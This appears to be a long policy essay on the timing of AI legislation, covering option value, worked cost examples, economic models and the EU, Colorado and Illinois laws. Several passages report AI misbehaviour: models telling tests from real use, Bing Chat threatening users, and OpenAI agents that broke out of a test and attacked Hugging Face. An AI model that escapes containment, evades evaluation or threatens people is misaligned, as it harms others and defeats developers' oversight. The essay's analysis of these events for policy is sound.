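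Waiting may also produce less evidence than legislators hope for. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. AI companies have already had to decide without proof. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

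### Option value

Economists measure what a decision-maker gains by waiting as "option value", an idea that goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated it with a simple case. A planner can develop a piece of land now, which she can't reverse, or preserve it and decide again later, when she will know more about the costs and benefits of development.

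Suppose developing the land will later turn out to be worth either 60 more than preserving it or 40 less, with equal probability (these figures are invented). The average gain is 10, so a planner who relied on averages would favour development. If she waits, she will develop only in the good case, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 60 = 30. The difference of 20 is the option value. She should wait unless developing now would earn her more than 20 in the meantime.

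In general, if B is the later benefit of development compared with preservation, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen, then:

option value = E[max(0, B)] − max(0, E[B])

The value of information can never be negative, because a planner who learns something useless can ignore it and decide as she would have anyway. This is true even if she is not averse to risk.

Waiting has option value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. The OECD lists the chance to gather new information as a condition alongside uncertainty and irreversibility, and Fisher notes that without it, nobody would gain from postponing a decision. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that the original argument, which concerned land development, assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land.

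People learn about AI's risks largely by building models and using them, and much of what they learn stays inside AI companies. A legislature that waits without getting this information may know little more at the end than at the start.

### When both the harm and the law are hard to reverse

Option value, the benefit of keeping choices open until people know more, can support opposite conclusions about AI. It favors delaying whichever step is irreversible, which could be releasing a dangerous model or passing a costly law.

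In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) examined the same conflict in pollution policy. He imagined a policy that would end emissions of a pollutant at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. The expected benefit was $2.5 billion, so under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, society should adopt it at once. But in ten years people would learn whether the pollutant did $10 or $30 of damage per ton each year. Waiting was slightly better, because it would save an expected $1.33 billion in policy costs and cause an expected $1.24 billion in extra damage.

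He then halved the assumed rate at which the pollutant breaks down, from 2% to 1% a year, which made the damage harder to reverse. The expected extra damage from waiting rose to $1.49 billion, and acting at once became better than waiting.

Pindyck also changed the two possible levels of damage from $10 and $30 to $0 and $40, which left the average the same. Waiting then became much more attractive, even with the slower breakdown. Greater uncertainty is a reason to wait in this model because society would regret an unnecessary, expensive policy more, even though the chance of adopting one stays the same. People who are worried about AI often draw the opposite conclusion and treat deep uncertainty as a reason to act quickly. However, Pindyck's pollutant does its damage gradually, and society can still act after ten years, whereas an AI disaster might do most of its damage before legislators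 could respond.

According to the abstract of a talk by the economist Charles Sims, the cost of an inflexible policy often matters more in such models than the permanence of environmental damage. Sims was re-examining that result for cases where crossing a tipping point sets off irreversible damage. Those cases resemble an AI disaster more closely than slow pollution does.

AI laws are partly reversible. Regulators and Congress eased section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within eight years, but companies could not recover what they had already spent on it. Some AI harms, such as deaths, are irreversible, while others, such as a breach of a company's computer systems, may be costly to repair but not permanent. The case for acting early is therefore stronger for AI risks that could cause irreversible harm.

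### A worked example

Invented numbers can show how these considerations compare. Suppose an AI risk has a 0.5 probability of being serious, and serious harm would cost 100. If legislators pass a rule now that costs 10 and prevents 60% of the harm, the expected loss is 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30.

If legislators wait and the risk is serious, there is a probability q that the harm comes before they act, at the full cost of 100. Otherwise they learn of the danger in time and pass a better rule. It also costs 10 but prevents 90% of the harm, so the loss is 20. If the risk isn't serious, they pass nothing and lose nothing. The expected loss from waiting is:

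0.5 × (100q + 20(1 − q)) = 40q + 10

This is less than 30 only if q is below 0.50. Legislators should therefore wait only if they will probably find out about a serious danger before it does harm.

The argument from haste adds another loss to waiting. If harm always provokes a bad law that adds a loss of 10, the expected loss from waiting rises to 45q + 10, and the threshold falls from 0.50 to about 0.44. This changes the decision only for someone who thinks q lies between those two figures. To bring the threshold down to 0.25, the loss from the bad law would have to be 80, nearly as much as the loss from the disaster itself.

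The table shows how the threshold moves when one assumption at a time changes.

| Change to the example | Waiting is better if q is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.50 |
| A bad law costing 10 follows any harm | 0.44 |
| Legislators can recover half the cost of the early rule if the risk proves not to be serious | 0.44 |
| The risk has a 0.2 probability of being serious, instead of 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Legislators can upgrade the early rule to the better one for free, if they learn of a serious danger in time | 0.20 |

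Doubts about whether the risk is serious greatly strengthen the case for waiting. If the chance that it is serious is less than one in six, legislators should wait even if they are certain to learn of the danger too late, because the early rule costs more than the harm it can be expected to prevent. The ability to improve a law after passing it strengthens the case for acting early more than any other factor. Much of the advantage of waiting in this example comes from getting a better rule, and legislators can also get one by upgrading an early rule.

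Legislators could also try to reduce q. Suppose q is 0.6, so waiting costs 34 and the early rule costs 30. A disclosure rule costs 2 and cuts q to 0.3 because legislators find out about dangers sooner. The total is then 2 + 40 × 0.3 + 10 = 24, which is lower than either alternative. But if legislators learned less from the disclosure rule and it only cut q to 0.5, the total would be 32, and the stricter early rule would be better.

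Nobody knows the value of q for any serious AI risk, and reasonable people can put it above or below 0.50. Much of the dispute over when to legislate is about this number, though few participants describe it that way.

### An economic model of gradual adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a more general model of learning about a dangerous technology. They asked how fast a society should adopt a technology that speeds up economic growth but may turn out to have very harmful uses.

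Their economy consists of many sectors, each of which can use the old technology or the new one. They assume the following:

- The new technology improves faster than the old one.
- It may lead to a "disaster", which means that its harmful uses become apparent. Nobody knows in advance whether this will happen.
- After a disaster, some sectors can't go back to the old technology.
- The damage is proportional to how capable the new technology is.
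- People learn as time passes. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, and they learn at the same speed however widely they use the technology.

A planner who wants the best outcome for society compares what a sector would gain today with what it might lose later. The sector should adopt the new technology only if:

αN − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g) + (δ − α)N / (ρ − h)]

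Here O and N are the quality of the old and new technologies, which grow at rates g and h. In this sector, the new technology has productivity α and would do damage δ. The current belief that a disaster will ever come is μ, the rate at which it would arrive is λ, and the probability that the sector couldn't switch back is η. The discount rate, ρ, measures how much less people value future output than present output.

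The left side is the immediate gain, and the right side is the expected loss from a disaster, which includes the damage and the output the sector would forgo from the old technology. At first, only the sectors with the least potential for harm should adopt the new technology. Others should follow as μ falls, and adoption usually starts slowly and speeds up later.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster technological progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. This happens when the damage would be larger than the benefits, because a more capable technology does more harm every year after a disaster. When the damage would be small, faster progress is a reason to adopt the technology sooner.

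In the paper's numerical example, a disaster has a 20% chance of ever happening and, if it does happen, would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors that use the technology couldn't switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, but almost 60 years if the new one grows at 3.8%.

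Such caution is less extreme than it may seem because people in this example learn slowly. By the same updating rule, 20 years without a disaster would lower their estimate of the chance of one from 20% to only about 8%, and 40 years to about 3%.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but regulators would need to know a great deal about each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman also propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with little potential for harm are free to adopt the technology and the others may not use it until a set date.

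For the timing of legislation, this means restricting the most dangerous uses early and relaxing the rules as evidence of safety accumulates. People who want to delay a law until harm has occurred are recommending the opposite.

The model is a weak guide to frontier AI legislation in particular. It covers restrictions on sectors that use a technology, whereas laws such as SB 53 apply to the companies that develop it. It also leaves out foreign competition and the possibility that regulation fails or wastes money. The result depends on people learning about the technology's dangers equally fast however little they use it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that if people had to use AI to discover its dangers, some early experiments would be worthwhile. They also warn that their conclusions should be interpreted with caution, since nobody has good estimates of the quantities involved.

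Another difficulty is that AI companies keep replacing their models. In the example, a year without incident is reassuring because the same danger has had another year to appear. But a year without incident with this year's models is less reassuring about next year's models if they can do things no earlier model could.

### The case for waiting

Adam Thierer, one of the policy analysts who criticised the June order against Fable 5, favours what he calls "permissionless innovation". Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* summarises this as an approach in which the government enforces existing laws and helps industry regulate itself through voluntary standards and similar "soft law", instead of writing special rules for AI in advance.

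There are good reasons to wait for evidence. Laws on fraud, negligence and unsafe products already apply to many of the harms AI could cause, and judges can adapt them to cases that no legislator foresaw. The harm done by a premature rule is also easy to overlook. If the rule delays a useful medical tool, the patients who would have benefited never find out, so they don't complain. Legislators hear much more from people whom a product has harmed.

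Existing law works best for harms that are common, limited and easy to trace to a company. After a catastrophe, a court could order compensation that no company could afford. Companies can also drop voluntary standards, as Anthropic did with its own promise to pause.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed case for restraint in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to have large effects, as earlier technologies did, but to remain under human control. They argue that if AI turns out to be normal in this sense, drastic interventions based on fear of superintelligent AI would make things much worse.

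Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing policy on estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay, they contrast such estimates with insurance prices, which are based on records of past losses. No such records exist for AI catastrophes. They want governments to reduce the uncertainty through research and to invest in "resilience", meaning society's capacity to deal with harm when it occurs.

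*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. The commentator Stephen Downes quotes three of the paper's objections to extraordinary measures: they restrict activity because of harms that people only anticipate, they limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and they bypass the normal processes of government.

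Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience before there is proof. They warn that policymakers who don't will be forced into measures that are more onerous and less effective. Anthropic gave a very similar warning about knee-jerk regulation in 2024, but it would use the time before a crisis to set rules for developers rather than to strengthen society's defences.

Option value helps to explain one advantage of resilience. Stronger computer security is useful whether or not criminals attack with AI, so a government that pays for it will regret little if the AI risk proves to be small. But building resilience is slow, unglamorous work that many organisations have to do, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it.

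Their objection to probabilities is less convincing as a reason to wait. Legislators can decline to assign a number to q, but they still have to decide whether to pass a rule. If they wait, they are acting as though harm probably won't come before the evidence does, or as though a rule would do little good.

Critics also dispute how much time there will be to learn. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues reject the idea that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists, and expect a profound jump in capabilities. If AI spreads slowly, people will probably notice problems while they are still small, which means a low q, but a sudden jump would leave much less time to notice them.

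The incidents of summer 2026 support each side on different points. The damage was limited and the companies learned from it, as Narayanan and Kapoor might have expected. But OpenAI's agents broke out of a test before customers were using them in that way, and slow adoption by businesses gives little protection against harm that starts on a developer's own computers.

### The case for acting before there is proof

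In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to demands for strong evidence before any regulation. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but they argue that those who demand it usually treat the existing evidence as representative, even though the AI industry has a great deal of control over what anyone can find out.

Their example of selective disclosure is Bing Chat, an assistant Microsoft announced in February 2023. It sometimes became hostile and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong, so other researchers couldn't learn from it.

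Companies may also avoid finding out whether their products are dangerous. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers in their products, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. Unless the law requires such records, a company may be safer not creating them.

Other gaps in the evidence would exist even if every company were honest. Researchers can more easily measure whether a chatbot insults people than how it affects society over several years. They also have no data on disasters that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say those successes made engineers more inclined to disregard safety warnings.

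They also compare the AI industry with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which delayed regulation for years by insisting that the science was unsettled. They quote Newsom's veto of SB 1047 as one of several recent demands for evidence about AI.

That history shows that an industry can misuse a demand for proof, but not that every such demand is a delaying tactic. Independent scientists disagree about catastrophic risk from AI, whereas tobacco companies disputed a link with cancer that strong evidence already supported. The stronger part of the argument is that companies have the information. For example, the public learned of Anthropic's breaches in 2026 only when the company disclosed them.

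Casper and colleagues avoid demanding rules without evidence by distinguishing between two kinds of regulation. "Substantive" regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, much like a ban on a food ingredient. "Process" regulation governs how they go about it, much like a requirement for nutrition labels. Uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to hurry with a process rule, because the rule helps to produce the missing evidence.

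They list 15 goals for process rules. Among other things, governments could:

- set up institutes to study AI risks and evaluate systems,
- require developers to register frontier models, even those used only internally,
- require risk assessments by the developer and by an independent third party,
- protect whistleblowers and require prompt reports of serious incidents.

By their count, as of February 2025 the United States had fully met only one of these goals, by setting up a government institute. State laws have since added some disclosure duties.

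This proposal corresponds to the disclosure rule in the worked example, which was better than acting or waiting as long as it was cheap and informative. Casper and colleagues say that process rules are usually far less burdensome than substantive ones, and that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what the proposal contains. They call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible".

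That may be true of registering a model, but it is too optimistic about process rules in general. Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley, a process rule that requires audits of internal controls, became the most expensive part of the act. An independent assessment of every frontier model could also become expensive, especially for smaller developers.

Opponents also worry that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence is supposed to work. This assumes that policymakers interpret the information sensibly. Legislators might instead overreact to an alarming incident report, though they could overreact to a news story just as easily.

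### A position in between

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, and sixteen other academics called for policy based on science. The group included Narayanan and Li, who had criticized SB 1047 and later helped lead California's expert group. They wrote that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence about the risks. Casper and colleagues found the group's milestones too vague to be workable, and pointed out that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to examine the argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

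Bommasani has since proposed more specific ways for governments to get the evidence. He favours incentives for testing models before release, compulsory disclosure of safety practices to governments and the public, and better monitoring of harm after release. He would also legally protect outside researchers who test models in good faith, because they can face bans or lawsuits under companies' terms of service.

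These proposals overlap a great deal with the 15 goals. They differ mainly in how much governments should require of companies. Casper and colleagues would let governments require an independent risk assessment, while Bommasani would encourage companies to work with trusted outside testers. He also puts more emphasis on "marginal risk", the risk that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. That comparison can stop legislators from blaming AI for old problems, but it can be hard to make before anyone has misused a new model.

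Bommasani also supports if-then rules, which set duties in advance that apply only once someone observes a specified capability or harm. People who disagree about whether or when the evidence will appear could agree on what should happen if it does. They would still have to agree on what counts as evidence, which Newsom's veto message left unclear.

### How fast AI and laws move

One common measure of AI progress is the length of task a model can complete, counted by how long the task would take a skilled person. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. The length therefore at least tripled in a year, or doubled every seven or eight months. More recent estimates are faster, with the UK AI Security Institute putting the doubling time at about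 four months in May 2026.

The table compares both rates with the time that some AI laws take.

| Legislative period | Approximate length | Growth in task length if it triples each year | Growth if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time the FRONTIER Act would give large developers to publish safety plans | 1 year | 3 times | 8 times |
| From the introduction of SB 1047 in California to the date SB 53 took effect | 2 years | 9 times | 64 times |
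| From the proposal of the EU's AI Act to its approval by the European Parliament | 3 years | 27 times | 512 times |

Longer tasks aren't necessarily more dangerous, so these figures don't mean that the risk will grow 64 times in two years. Bengio and colleagues also consider it plausible that progress will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically before 2030. But even at the slower rate, a legislature that starts drafting a law for today's models will probably end up regulating quite different ones.

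Detailed rules can become outdated whether legislators write them early or wait for evidence. An early law may list tests that are obsolete by the time it applies. A law based on evidence from an incident may be just as dated after two years of negotiation and another year for companies to prepare.

Slow legislation also affects how long legislators can reasonably wait for evidence. Suppose, in the worked example, that a serious risk has a 20% chance of causing harm each year. If the early rule could take effect at once, the chance of harm coming first would pass the threshold of 0.50 after about three years of waiting. A legislature that spent eighteen months gathering evidence and two years passing a law would take three and a half years. In reality the early law would also take time to pass, and neither choice protects anyone from harm that comes before either law could be in force. A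 faster way to put rules into effect would therefore help whichever option legislators chose.

The speed of AI development also reduces what legislators gain from waiting. In Fisher's version of the land problem, the planner's uncertainty ends before she makes her second decision. Legislators who spend two years studying AI will understand the models they started with much better, but by then companies will have released newer ones that nobody has studied for long.

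## How can a law be passed early and corrected later?

In the worked example, the case for acting early improved most when legislators could upgrade an early rule without spending time or political effort, but real corrections take both. The European Union (EU) and Colorado both passed broad AI laws in 2024, and both rewrote them before some of the most demanding duties took effect. Illinois passed a narrower law in July 2026, and within a week an incident showed a gap in it.

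### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by purpose. A system that screened job applicants, for example, would be "high-risk", and its provider would have to manage its risks, document how it worked and make sure people could oversee it. A chatbot's provider would mainly have to make sure people were told it was a machine.

This design did not suit models with many possible purposes. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the EU was still negotiating, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for providers of the models behind such products. That November, the French, German and Italian governments tried to replace those duties with codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect. The final act, which Parliament approved in March 2024, kept binding duties. Every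 provider of a general-purpose model must document it, and providers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents.

The 2021 proposal largely missed the technology that soon mattered most, which is the flaw opponents of early laws predict. Legislators fixed it only because they were slow. If they had passed the act within eighteen months, they would have finished a month before ChatGPT came out.

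The rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, as planned, but the high-risk rules were not ready for their start date. They rely on technical standards that set out in detail how a provider can comply, and the European standards bodies were late in writing them. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to its preamble, late standards and late national authorities had made compliance more expensive than expected. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to a guide to the changes, *Digital Omnibus on AI*. That was six days before the first of the old deadlines, so until then companies had to keep preparing for a deadline that would probably be postponed.

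Late standards don't explain every change. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Omnibus was also one of ten packages to simplify EU law that followed a call by EU leaders. Most of the packages had nothing to do with AI. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the original proposal, estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million. The Commission did not write a formal impact assessment, saying the amendments were technical.

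One amendment was unrelated to standards. Since February 2025, companies had to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Now they only have to take measures to help staff gain that understanding. This change weakened a duty already in force, contrary to the guide's claim that the Omnibus rolled back nothing in force.

The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start once standards or similar guidance became available, or on the later dates at the latest. In March 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on fixed dates, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Companies send experts to the committees that write the standards, so under the Commission's plan they could have postponed their duties by working slowly. Fixed dates remove that incentive, but the EU will face the same choice if the standards are late again in 2027.

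The Omnibus also made the AI Act stricter in one respect. In January 2026 people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. The amendment bans AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It also bans systems that predictably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Legislators were responding to a scandal and could add the ban to a bill they were already working on, as the US Congress did with the safety rule in its 1938 drug bill.

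### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was the first broad state law on AI in the United States. It covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment, and had little to do with frontier AI. It required developers of these systems, and the businesses that used them, to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination. The businesses also had to assess each system's impact. Polis had reservations and asked legislators to improve the act before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

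A bill to amend Colorado's AI Act failed in May 2025. That August, at a special session Governor Polis called mainly because of a budget shortfall, negotiators could not agree on how to divide liability between developers and the businesses that used their systems, so legislators only postponed the start date to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced the act with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, and mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system has influenced an important decision about them.

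Some of this trouble came from acting first. Courts usually rely on earlier cases to decide what "reasonable care" means, and hardly any cases had dealt with discrimination by AI. Missing standards were a smaller problem than in Europe, because companies could defend themselves by following a risk management framework that a federal agency had already published. Lobbying probably explains most of the rest. Technology companies and investors campaigned against the act from the start, and the long wait before it took effect gave them two legislative sessions and a special session to change it.

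Legislators can learn from an early law only if it takes effect. The original act never applied to anyone, so two years of argument produced no evidence about whether it would have reduced discrimination.

### Illinois SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face. He complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

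*Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Illinois legislators announced the bill only on 13 May. It became law less than eight weeks later, which was less time than Britain took to pass the Dangerous Dogs Act, and no disaster had prompted it. Illinois could move quickly because it took most of the text from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Industry lobbyists encouraged the copying because similar laws in several states would amount to a "de facto" national standard.

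The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the law is formally called, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties fall on those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. These large developers must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it,
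- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model,
- send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months,
- report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger,
- hire an independent auditor every year.

The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

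The main novelty of SB 315 is the audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says no earlier American law required. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, though it can remove trade secrets and sensitive details. But the auditor checks only whether the developer has followed its own framework and the law's other rules, so a developer with a vague framework could pass easily. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* points out that nobody has to judge whether the model is dangerous or whether the safeguards are good enough.

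Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but a late amendment delayed the framework and audit duties from 2027 to January 2028. Capitol News Illinois reports the change without giving a reason, but the most likely one is a shortage of auditors. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because accountants lack expertise in AI safety and AI safety researchers lack experience with formal audits. Daniel Didech, who worked on the bill in the Illinois House, said that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. If he was right, the extra year was unnecessary, but otherwise it may be too short, because the law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and hardly any exist for frontier AI.

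The attack on Hugging Face exposed a different fault. Even if SB 315 had been in force that July, OpenAI might not have had to report it. The law counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents had injured nobody. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but only above the same high threshold of casualties or damage as in the FRONTIER Act. A model deceiving its developer counts too, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI could have disputed that either condition was met.

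The drafters apparently assumed that a dangerous loss of control would hurt people physically. This fault comes from acting early, because they wrote the definition before any such incident had become public. It would be easy to correct, since deleting the words "causing death or bodily injury" would bring the law close to the federal FRONTIER Act, which treats any loss of control as reportable.

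### Disclosure and incident reporting

Legislators who want to act early but expect to make mistakes have several options. The least risky is to ask for information first, as the disclosure rule in the worked example does.

Romano indirectly supports this approach. She argues that Congress could have written the governance rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as disclosure requirements, which would have cost companies less and followed the traditional method of federal securities law.

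The main weakness of disclosure, as SB 315's 72-hour clause shows, is that officials learn only what the definitions cover. A second problem is that few people may see the reports. Like California, Illinois exempts them from its freedom of information law, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2029. Officials may pass individual reports to legislators before then, but they don't have to. But secrecy also makes companies more willing to be candid and protects details that hackers could use.

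### If-then rules

Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and AI policy researcher, gave the best-known account of if-then rules in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In his main example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that consumers couldn't easily get such help from it. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, whose Responsible Scaling Policy uses such rules.

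He explained why such a rule could appeal to people with opposite forecasts. Someone who thinks a capability is decades away expects the rule to impose little burden, and someone who expects the capability next year gets a safeguard in time. Companies can also prepare before the duty applies.

Critics say that tests may miss the capability, particularly if the model can distinguish them from ordinary use. A rule can reduce this problem by requiring safeguards unless the developer can show that the capability is absent, but developers will then sometimes pay for protection they don't need. Another criticism concerns the safeguards themselves. Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI, criticised Anthropic's first policy in 2023 for never stating how much risk was acceptable. Without a stated limit, he argued, nobody can tell whether the promised safeguards are sufficient.

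Illinois lets large developers choose both their thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities and their measures for reducing the risk. They must state these in a framework, and the state can fine them for breaking it. But a developer can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This clause would still have allowed Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its promise to pause.

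The EU's rule for the most powerful general-purpose models is harder for a company to rewrite. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, and the stricter duties then apply. Computing power is much easier to measure than a model's ability to help make weapons, but it is a rough substitute. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models may fall below the threshold.

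### Sunset and review clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it, whereas a review clause only requires somebody to examine the law and report on it. Both should force legislators to reconsider the law once they know more and feel calmer.

Romano made her fullest case for such clauses in a later paper, *Regulating in the Dark*. She argues that legislators usually pass major financial laws before anyone understands the crisis that prompted them, and that the American political system makes a law hard to change even when most people agree it should be changed. She would therefore include automatic review and reconsideration in every crisis-driven financial law. She would also let regulators grant exemptions to test alternatives on a small scale.

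Larry Ribstein, who wrote the blog post, had proposed sunset clauses in a book on Sarbanes-Oxley with Henry Butler. They called legislation a "one-way regulatory ratchet" and argued that a panic can produce new rules but no comparable panic removes them, because companies get used to the costs and stop fighting. They quoted Michael Oxley, one of the act's two main sponsors, who said he would have given smaller companies more flexibility if he had "another crack at it". Yet Congress did exempt small companies from the most expensive part of the act, even though no sunset clause forced it to. Rules can evidently be loosened when the companies that want relief are well organised.

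Coffee objects that a sunset clause makes a law easier to end if lobbies regain their influence once voters lose interest. The lobbies only have to prevent a vote on renewing the law, rather than persuade Congress to repeal it. For example, Congress passed the federal ban on assault weapons in 1994 with a ten-year limit and let it lapse in September 2004, although polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it. Gun owners who opposed the ban cared more about it than its supporters did.

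A sunset clause does not guarantee that Congress will improve a law when renewing it. The 2006 renewal of the USA PATRIOT Act, for example, added the wording that the government used to justify its phone records programme.

The EU AI Act lets the Commission amend certain details for five years at a time. This power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before a period ends, and the Commission has to report on it beforehand. If legislators do nothing, the power continues, so opponents have to win a decision in Parliament or the Council to stop it. This keeps the power in place if attention fades, but also makes it more likely to be renewed without careful review.

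Coffee's objection is strongest for duties that an industry would like to escape, such as audits, and much weaker for emergency powers, because officials usually want to keep them. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit on provisional orders, for example, would make the government justify a longer ban. A law could therefore combine short time limits on emergency powers with permanent reporting duties and regular reviews.

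SB 315 contains a review clause of this kind. Each year from January 2029, the state's emergency management agency must send the legislature a report that includes any changes it recommends. The clause is weak because legislators can ignore the report. The first report will also come two and a half years after the Hugging Face attack, a long time to wait for a five-word correction.

### Standards set by an agency

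A legislature can write a general duty into a statute and let an agency or standards body work out the details. The agency can then update them without a new law. The oversight board created by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act used such a power to simplify audits in 2007.

The EU AI Act, for example, orders the Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when technology makes that necessary. The Commission notifies Parliament and the Council, which normally have three months to object. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make amendments. If training becomes much more efficient, the EU can adjust the rule in months, whereas an American state with a threshold in its statute has to pass a bill.

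The main weakness is delay, as happened with the EU's high-risk rules. The EU had provided for substitutes in case the standards were late, such as common specifications from the Commission, but the substitutes were late too. Illinois runs a similar risk because SB 315 relies on auditing standards but doesn't require any agency to write them.

A company that opposes a standard can also lobby an agency out of public view, which is the kind of quiet politics Culpepper describes. In the United States, it can sue as well. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress has to say plainly what the agency may change.

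### Bills kept ready for a policy window

The last method is to draft a bill before it is needed, as Britain did for pandemics. After a 2016 exercise that simulated an influenza outbreak, officials drafted a bill that became the basis of the Coronavirus Act. The government introduced the act on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. Most of its temporary powers were due to lapse after two years, and the House of Commons had to vote on them every six months.

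Preparation saved time, but the draft didn't fit the emergency perfectly. The government imposed its lockdowns mainly under a public health law from 1984. The new act gave the police powers over people who might be infectious, but officers often misunderstood those powers. The Crown Prosecution Service reviewed charges brought under the act in its first year and found that every one was wrong.

An AI bill drafted in advance could fail in the same way if, for example, its drafters prepared for hacking and the next incident involved a biological weapon.

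The FRONTIER Act is the most developed proposal in Congress for a federal law, and SB 315 includes a clause that prepares for one. If the federal rules on incident reports and independent audits are at least equivalent to the state's, and the federal law addresses catastrophic risk in a comparable way, the state can let companies comply with the federal rules instead. A weak federal law would not qualify, though Congress could still override the state law directly.

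### Preparing for the next incident

Legislators who have a bill ready still need to find out quickly what went wrong. In November 2026, House Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and House Republican Nathaniel Moran launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. More than two dozen members had joined by the start of December, according to Lau and colleagues. The caucus plans to help write AI bills and also to act as a rapid-response body.

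The plan could help Congress avoid a common fault of crisis legislation, a rule that doesn't address the cause. But a caucus is an informal group of members, so it can't compel anyone to testify or hand over records. It will also depend partly on its contacts in industry, who may work for the company responsible. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, has its own investigators and legal powers to obtain evidence, and it is independent of the agency that regulates aviation. Congress has created no comparable body for AI.

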